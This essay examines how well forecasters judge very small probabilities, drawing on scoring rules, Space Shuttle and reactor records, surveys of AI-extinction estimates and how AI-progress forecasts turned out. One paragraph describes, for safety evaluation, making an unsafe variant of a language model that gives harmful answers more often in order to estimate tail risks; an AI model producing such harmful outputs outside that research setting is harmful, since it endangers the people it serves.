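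| True probability | Forecast | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.006 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for saying 60% on a fair coin flip is 10,000 times the penalty for estimating a 0.1% risk at 0.0001%. A forecaster with a spare hour would therefore improve their score more by working on the coin flips. Under the logarithmic score, the coin-flip penalty is only about 3.5 times as large, so small probabilities are worth some effort.

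*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between two probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on their relative difference. As a result, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true risk is 0.1%, someone who calls the event impossible gets a better expected score than someone who says 0.25%. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example and concludes that the rule encourages forecasts of zero.

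A prize for first place can make this worse, because it goes to whoever is ahead at the end of a tournament, even if an honest rival had the better expected score. If the true probability is 0.1%, then each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.0001% scores slightly better than a rival who honestly said 0.1%. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, she has a 95% chance of finishing ahead under either rule.

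The logarithmic score doesn't reduce the number of trials needed either. Its expected penalty of 0.006 per forecast is the average of 999 gains of about 0.001 and one loss of 6.9, so organisers still have to wait for the loss to occur.

### Space Shuttle flights

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, people working on the programme put the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher probabilities and NASA's managers gave the very low ones. The physicist Richard Feynman reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the commission that investigated the accident.

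Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before it favoured the managers' figure by only 1.3 to 1, but the loss favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. By the end of the programme, with 2 losses in 135 flights, the record favoured the engineers' figure by about 260,000 to 1. So few flights could distinguish between the two figures only because one of them was fairly large. If none of the 135 flights had ended in disaster, they would have been useless for choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

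NASA had useful evidence before the accident too. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials set the rocket record aside because those flights had carried no crew. Hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals on earlier shuttle flights. Managers were reassured because those shuttles landed safely, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

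Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's later risk model to earlier flights and found that the risk barely fell over the first 25, dropping substantially only after accidents had exposed the main dangers. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that this analysis put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. That may be somewhat high, since at that rate NASA had only a 12% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed model would have given at the time.

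### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have estimated much smaller probabilities and have a longer record to compare them with. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) examines claims that three newer reactor designs have a chance of between 1 in 10 million and about 7 in 10 million, per year of operation, of an accident that damages the reactor's core. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of 15,247 years, and Raju counted eight such accidents, or about one per 1,900 years of operation. Even at the highest claimed rate, we would expect about 0.01 accidents in that time.

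Raju argues that the conflict remains even if safety has improved exponentially. This is a good reason to distrust the industry's calculations, but it doesn't directly test the new designs, because the accidents happened in older ones. At the highest claimed accident rate, it would take about 4 million reactor-years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident, or more than 10,000 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

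Models of plants that have actually been running have done better. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, found that recent estimates for American reactors averaged about 1 in 20,000 per year. The United States had had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the average estimated rate, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time, so the estimates could well be right. (Most of them describe the plants after decades of safety improvements, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the models.)

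The same rate applied worldwide would predict fewer than one accident, whereas Raju counts eight. Siu and colleagues object to this comparison because it treats reactors with very different designs, operators and sites as interchangeable. The count is also disputed. A single tsunami caused the accidents at three Fukushima reactors, and treating them as one event reduces Raju's total to six. Benjamin and colleagues count only three core meltdowns worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the rate a major American safety study predicted in 1975, and they suggest the true risk then was four to ten times the prediction.

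So detailed models seem to have underestimated these dangers by a factor of roughly four to ten, while the shuttle managers' figure was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The difference is large, though two industries are a small sample.

### What models and component data add

Models can do better than judgement alone partly because engineers can test their parts separately. Raju describes a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million, because three subsystems would all have to fail and each would fail only once in a hundred years. Testing one subsystem's failure rate would take about 300 reactor-years, compared with about 3 million to test the final figure.

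However, multiplying the three rates assumes the failures are independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in that year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

A good model therefore has to include causes that several failures share, and writing the model down helps people look for these causes. According to Siu and colleagues, early reactor models showed that a small pipe break could matter more than the large break that designers had prepared for, and drew attention to human error and to backup systems failing together. When researchers compared predicted and observed reliability for five types of reactor system, the figures agreed reasonably well for four, and there was too little operating data to judge the fifth.

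Testing components can provide much more evidence than testing the whole system. By the time of the Challenger accident, shuttle flights had provided only 25 trials, but the shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times.

A person who estimates 0.0001% from judgement alone has no tested component probabilities to support the figure. Karger and colleagues recommend conditional trees partly because they break a tiny probability into a series of larger ones, which forecasters may find easier to estimate. Splitting it up makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but the probabilities on the branches are still guesses unless somebody has data on them.

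### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates a risk of 1 in a billion really gives the risk *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the argument's soundness. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first part of the sum is about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in a million. The total risk is therefore about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

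A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the times they give a drug, even though lives depend on it.

Their main example is a safety analysis done before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York. It put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The safety case did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any observer would see however high the risk was. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed. The corrected analysis gave an even lower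 risk, below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real.

The formula also applies to Raju's statistics. Raju calculates a chance of only 4 in 10²⁴ that the true accident rate is as low as 1 in 10 million. The chance that Raju was wrong to pool such different reactors is far larger.

### Does this inflate every small risk?

We can still call some things extremely unlikely even though any argument might be wrong, because the formula raises an estimate a lot only if the catastrophe would be fairly likely *given* a mistake. In a lottery where players choose 6 numbers from 49, a ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of the jackpot. The draw might be rigged, but a ticket holder has no reason to think that someone rigged it in her favour, so her chance remains about 1 in 14 million. Ord and colleagues reason similarly about whether dropping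 a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

Doubt about an argument could also lower an estimate, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has hardly any room to fall, while one of 10% could move either way. Using several independent arguments also helps, because the estimate loses its support only if all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments, though they still wanted more work on the chance that all three were wrong.

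The weak point in their method is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. They used 1 in 1,000 in their example. With 1 in a million instead, the total risk would be only 2 in a billion, or twice the report's figure. The result is a strong reason not to take a calculated risk of 1 in a billion at face value, but it doesn't establish the actual risk.

For judgements like the XPT's, the formula works best as a consistency check. Unlike most people who calculate a risk, a forecaster may already have allowed for her own mistakes. Suppose she gives AI-caused extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001% and admits a 1% chance that her whole picture of AI is badly wrong. She must then also believe that, even if that picture is wrong, the chance of such an extinction is at most 0.01%. She may be willing to defend that belief, but she should be aware that her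 forecast implies it.

### Pooling rare events

Since the next century will happen only once, researchers can test small probabilities by collecting many different events that forecasters consider equally unlikely. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 10,000 independent events and is calibrated, about 10 should happen, give or take 3. If 100 happen, the events she rates at 0.1% happen about 1% of the time. This makes it practical to catch a tenfold error at 0.1%, but 10,000 questions would be far too few to test forecasts of 0.0001%.

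Short questions that repeat would produce evidence faster. For example, asking every week whether a very large earthquake will strike each of 200 regions would produce over 10,000 outcomes a year, although aftershocks would make some of them depend on each other. A forecaster could do well on these questions by looking up how often earthquakes happen, so her success would be weak evidence that she could forecast events with no history.

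Pooling can also help estimate the chance of something new. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. In its simplest form, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen only once, divided by the total number of observations. If 20 of the causes in a list of 500 industrial accidents appear only once, the next accident has about a 4% chance of having a cause that isn't on the list. But the formula needs a long list of comparable events, and it gives the combined chance of all new causes without identifying any of them.

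### Replaying a simulated world

Researchers can replay a computer game from the same point as often as they like. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a forecasting test for the Forecasting Research Institute around Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Forecasters read a detailed report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will be true 30 to 210 turns later. One question is whether a civilisation called the Komi will have more than 25 cities on turn 240.

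So far, the test scores each forecast against one continuation of the game. Lee and colleagues propose continuing the same game many times with different random numbers and comparing the forecast with how often the event happens. In 30,000 continuations, an event with a probability of 0.1% would happen about 30 times, while one with a probability of 0.0001% would most likely never happen. Researchers could then estimate how wrong a forecaster was on a single question, which is impossible with real catastrophes.

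Researchers may not always need so many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut for AI language models, which researchers can also run repeatedly. They create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely to give a certain answer, each time it gives that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence.

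In early results from Freeciv, AI models gave a level that they estimated each civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, treasuries fell below it about half the time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper, found that more capable models scored better on one conventional threshold, but worse when the score also covered extreme outcomes. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a good record on ordinary questions could be a misleading guide to accuracy on rare ones.

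It is unclear how much of this would transfer to the real world. Across 30 AI models, scores on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world questions. But the Freeciv scores were about as closely related to the models' general ability, so this may only mean that better models are better at most things. There is even less evidence on people. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions, and their average forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Karger and colleagues, who suggested simulated worlds as training for forecasters of existential risk, acknowledge that a century of research has shown that skills are hard to transfer from one subject to another.

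Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests a more modest use of the game Freeciv, which is to compare how well forecasters do on different kinds of questions. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting Freeciv, but the gap between ordinary forecasts and forecasts of cause and effect might be similar in both. So might the gap between forecasting 10% events and 0.1% events. If good forecasters did badly on 0.1% events even in a simple game, it would be hard to trust them with such events anywhere else.

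Success in the game would be less informative. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set routines, so nothing can happen that the programmers didn't make possible. People forecasting real events also have to allow for dangers nobody has thought of, which may account for most of the risk when the calculated probability is tiny. Researchers could learn more about whether skill transfers by giving the same people both replayed games and a few thousand pooled real-world questions, then checking whether those who did well on one also did well on the other.

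## Whether people can tell one very small probability from another

Researchers have already asked people about the same small risk in two different ways, which is a simpler check than replaying a game thousands of times. If the two sets of answers differ enormously, at least one must be badly wrong, even if nobody knows the true figure.

### The same people, asked twice

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The institute asked them to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

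The Institute then asked people from the same sample a different version of the question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

| Who answered, and how | Any cause, by 2100 | AI, by 2100 |
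|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1 in X with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The new question lowered the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

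### The format or the examples

The survey changed two things at once, so its results can't show how much each of them mattered. The format could have lowered the answers because people tend to give percentages in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. To give a 1 in 30 million chance as a percentage, someone has to type 0.0000033%. The examples could have lowered them too, either by teaching people how rare a one-in-a-million event is or just by putting small numbers in front of them. (These people had also answered once before, which may have made some of them think harder.)

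To separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples, the Institute would need to randomly assign people to four groups, covering both formats (percentages and "1 in X") with and without examples. The published medians cover only two of these combinations.

Other research gives little reason to expect such a large effect from format alone. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the information suited the decision people had to make. In another experiment, people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies. But people in these experiments were reading numbers, and the results may be different when people produce them.

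A later version of the survey suggests that the examples affected people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the Institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. He wasn't sure how to interpret these answers. The respondents may have had no idea how large the risk was, or they may have chosen the lowest option to indicate that it was tiny.

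Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000 over a lifetime, or roughly 1 in 4 million per year, so her first guess would have been right if she had been thinking of a single year. Lightning was an unusually helpful comparison, though, and nobody knows of one that close for human extinction.

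As of 2024, the Institute had not tried the second version of the question on superforecasters or experts, and it doesn't appear to have published such a test since. The effect would probably be smaller for them, because many of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even a much smaller effect would matter. The AI experts' median for AI-caused extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', so if the second version lowered the experts' answers tenfold, the change would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

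### Billionths and zeros in the tournament

The XPT's participants also gave answers of very different sizes. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed their individual forecasts of extinction by 2100 and reported yearly risks. The table below converts these into risks for the whole period from 2023 to 2100. The percentiles leave out forecasts of exactly zero.

| Cause of extinction | Forecasts of exactly zero | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
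|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 of 157 | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% |
| AI | 7 of 163 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 10 of 161 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural causes, except diseases | 9 of 159 | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% |

For AI, a forecaster near the top of the range gave a probability almost 400,000 times as high as one near the bottom did. The highest forecast was 92%, and the lowest nonzero forecast was 1 in 100 billion.

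Much of this spread must reflect real disagreement about AI. But the answers for natural causes such as asteroids were also very spread out, with the 95th percentile more than 60,000 times the 5th, although scientists have good data on how often asteroids hit the Earth. Some participants may therefore have agreed that a danger was remote and still written down very different numbers for it.

The AI experts' answers were also more spread out when the probabilities were smaller. All but two of the 29 experts put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. For 2030, their highest answer was roughly 10 billion times their lowest.

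Seven of the 163 forecasters, or about 4%, gave AI-caused extinction a probability of exactly zero, and six of those seven were superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Grilo supposes they meant the risk was astronomically low. That is probably right, but then their zeros could stand for anything from 1 in a million to 1 in a quadrillion.

### Combining ten answers

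When individual answers are this far apart, the group's answer depends heavily on the method used to combine them. Suppose nine people put the risk of extinction at 1 in a million and a tenth puts it at 5%.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 340,000 | About 24,000 |
| Mean | About 1 in 200 | About 40 million |

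The geometric mean comes from multiplying the ten probabilities together and taking the tenth root:

((0.000001)⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10) ≈ 0.000003

If the tenth person said 50% instead, the mean would be ten times as high, the geometric mean would rise by about a quarter and the median would stay the same. Very low answers affect the geometric mean most. If one of the nine switched to 1 in a trillion, the geometric mean would fall by three quarters, and if one switched to zero, it would become zero.

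The best method depends on why the tenth person disagrees. If all ten people are equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct number for calculating expected deaths. But if the tenth person would have said 1 in 20 million after seeing a list of examples, the mean comes almost entirely from one person's misunderstanding. Using the median prevents that, but it also means ignoring a lone forecaster who has noticed a real danger.

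Grilo's figures for AI show the same problem on a smaller scale. The mean of the yearly risks is about 9 times the median and 22 times the geometric mean, excluding the zeros. Counting each of the seven zeros as 1 in a quadrillion would divide the geometric mean by about 3.5.

The XPT's headline numbers are medians, so a few strange answers hardly affect them. But a median can't correct a misunderstanding that most of the group shares. The public's figures were also medians, and they still fell by a factor of 600,000 or more.

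### What rounding loses

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and replaced the exact probabilities with broader categories, including ones that match the phrases US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the fine differences between them carried information.

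Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Some of that difference could come from arithmetic rather than from forecasters' ability to distinguish small probabilities. A correct forecast of a rare event has a low expected Brier score, so the same increase is a larger percentage of it. Rounding a correct forecast of 46% to 50% raises the expected score from 0.2484 to 0.25, which is less than 1% worse. Rounding a correct forecast of 1% to 5% raises it by the same amount, from 0.0099 to 0.0115, which is 16% worse.

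"Very rare" also means something different in a geopolitical tournament than in the XPT. The tournament mostly avoided events that looked very unlikely, and its few hundred questions would have been too few to test a probability of 0.1% anyway. The study is strong evidence that forecasters can tell 10% from 15%, but it can't show whether they can tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

### Extreme odds and rare deaths

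People are wrong far too often when they give extreme odds. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to answer factual questions and give the odds that their answers were right. At odds of 1,000 to 1, people were right only 81% to 88% of the time. At a million to 1, they were right 90% to 96% of the time, so they made tens of thousands of times as many mistakes as their odds implied.

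People did make fewer mistakes when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave 1,000 to 1. But the error rate fell only to between a half and a third of its level at 1,000 to 1, even though the odds were a thousand times larger. People were judging their own knowledge in these tests, and a forecaster who is overconfident about facts won't necessarily misjudge the risk of a catastrophe.

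In 1978 the same psychologists and two colleagues published a study of how people estimate the frequency of different causes of death. People generally gave higher estimates for more common causes, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They sometimes also got the order wrong. For example, they thought botulism, a kind of food poisoning, killed more Americans than lightning, although lightning killed about 50 times as many. The researchers thought that vivid or widely reported deaths were easier to remember and therefore seemed more common. People who have seen many films about killer robots might overestimate the risk from AI for the same reason.

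In a 2001 paper, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people can distinguish very small probabilities. They told different groups that a chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million chance of causing a fatal accident. The groups rated the plant as similarly dangerous, despite the hundredfold range in probability. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich comparisons to tell such risks apart, with familiar dangers placed along the probability scale. This supports the Institute's use of examples, although its list gave people numbers with little context.

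Training in probability might not help enough. In a 1948 experiment, Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had people bid for chances to win a prize. Professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overvalued the smallest chances, just as students did. None of those chances was below 1%, however, so the experiment didn't cover the probabilities that matter most for extinction.

### Better ways to ask

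Odds are easier to write than long decimals but easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. Giving both risks out of a million, as 2,000 and about 1,400, avoids this mistake.

Some experts find frequencies hard to use. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from specialists in oesophageal cancer, which is rare in the Netherlands. The specialists found it difficult or impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics. People would probably find it even harder to picture a million versions of the next century.

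A better answer scale may reduce the number of 0% answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared typed answers with marks on a line from 0% to 100%, with or without a magnifier. People used 0%, 50% and 100% less often on both lines than when they typed a number, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. But lines can also cause errors. The cancer specialists seemed to space out their marks to look neat.

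Readers suggested other methods in the comments on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's research plans. One reader proposed first asking people whether a risk is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and only then asking for an exact number. Each step is a simple comparison, but tired forecasters may stop too early, so it would be wise to start half of them at the bottom of the scale.

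The same reader suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply. For example, the superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 100 AI catastrophes by 2030 would lead to extinction, compared with almost 1 in 5 by 2100, although medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly. More powerful AI later in the century could explain the difference, but a forecaster who gave those answers should at least notice it.

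Grilo added that forecasters may be imagining a different event from the one in the question. The population would fall below the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors only if 99.99994% of people died. Someone who imagines 99% dying is picturing a disaster with 80 million survivors, which could be much more likely. Asking about several death tolls between 10% and extinction would make this mistake easier to spot.

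Another remedy is to break a risk into steps with larger probabilities. The forecaster Eli Lifland, for example, divided existential risk from AI by 2100 into six steps, gave each a probability between 75% and 95%, and multiplied them to get about 35%. Lowering each probability by 15 percentage points would reduce the result to about 11%.

Small errors matter even more when the steps are unlikely. Six steps with a 10% chance each have a combined probability of 1 in a million, while six with a 20% chance each have a combined probability of 64 in a million. People who break a risk into steps can also overlook other ways the catastrophe could happen, which would make their estimate too low.

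The Forecasting Research Institute planned to find out which of these methods work. Morris writes that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. The Institute wanted to see whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds. It was also testing questions about whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one.

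In 2024, Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about low probabilities. In early data from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others. Karger warned that this might not hold up with more data, and the Institute doesn't appear to have published the final results.

Karger wants researchers to start with risks whose frequencies are known, such as dying from lightning or a falling fridge, then move to harder questions. One of his examples is the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past frequencies still help here, but forecasters also have to allow for changes in technology. Success on questions like this would make it more plausible that people can handle unfamiliar risks, though applying that result to extinction would still be a big leap.

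### The order of risks and their size

People may be able to put risks in the right order even if they can't tell how large each one is. In the public survey, people rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as AI-caused extinction when they answered in percentages, and twice as likely when they filled in the X in "1 in X". The order had to stay the same, because AI-caused extinction is one kind of extinction, but the ratio could have changed a great deal. It changed little, even though the probabilities fell by a factor of more than half a million.

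Similarly, XPT participants as a group rated AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war, and nuclear war more likely than natural causes. The order was the same for the median, the mean and the geometric mean. Agreement about the order doesn't make it correct, as the mistake about botulism and lightning shows.

If several dangers would do similar damage and cost about the same to study, a good ranking helps an official who can afford to study only one. But the official can't use the ranking to decide whether the top danger deserves any money. The threshold for the finance minister's $10 billion precaution was 0.02%. The public's first estimate for AI was 100 times that threshold, and its second was 1/6,000 of it.

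Karger advises redoing such calculations with different groups' forecasts and being less confident in any conclusion that changes. He had in mind differences like that between 0.3% and 3%. A switch from 2% to 1 in 30 million would change almost all decisions about extinction risk that depend on its size.

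## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can check yet whether the risk of extinction from AI is closer to 2% or 1 in 30 million. But forecasters have also predicted how quickly AI would improve, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Most predicted slower progress than actually occurred, and superforecasters often predicted the slowest progress.

### The XPT's first results

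The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 XPT questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored only about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

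However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that predicted current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the first rule but not the second.

The superforecasters did badly on AI. This table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

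| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise for both groups. Without it, the averages rise to 12.2% and 30%.

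All four AI results were better than forecasters expected. That looks worse for them than a low probability for one test score, because a score can take many values. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

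Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk, but the Institute's accuracy measure apparently combines all subjects, so a good forecast about hydrogen counts as much as one about MATH. Accuracy on the AI questions would matter more to someone deciding whose view of AI risk to trust, but there were only four of these, all closely related, which is too few to rank individual forecasters.

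### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. Many of these forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

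| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
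| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. His own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's but still far too low.

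Some forecasts overestimated progress. Todd's median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best score at the end of 2025 was near 80%. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. However, the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

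Company leaders were also too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The optimists did much worse on AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions. Of its five settled predictions, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site counts a prediction as a failure if it misses its date, whereas Todd considers how late it was, so he would treat a prediction that came true a year late as nearly right.

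Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss and didn't calculate a score for each group. He had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so evidence of fast progress supports that argument, although he judges his own numbers harshly.

### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, "top human and AI superforecasters" gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

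AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that they sometimes can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents needed about 88 hours, and that converting the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

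This looks like a clear forecasting error, but Alexander doesn't name the forecasters or give the question's wording, which matters a great deal. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had asked a similar question as part of LEAP, about whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Problem. It collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

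Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030.

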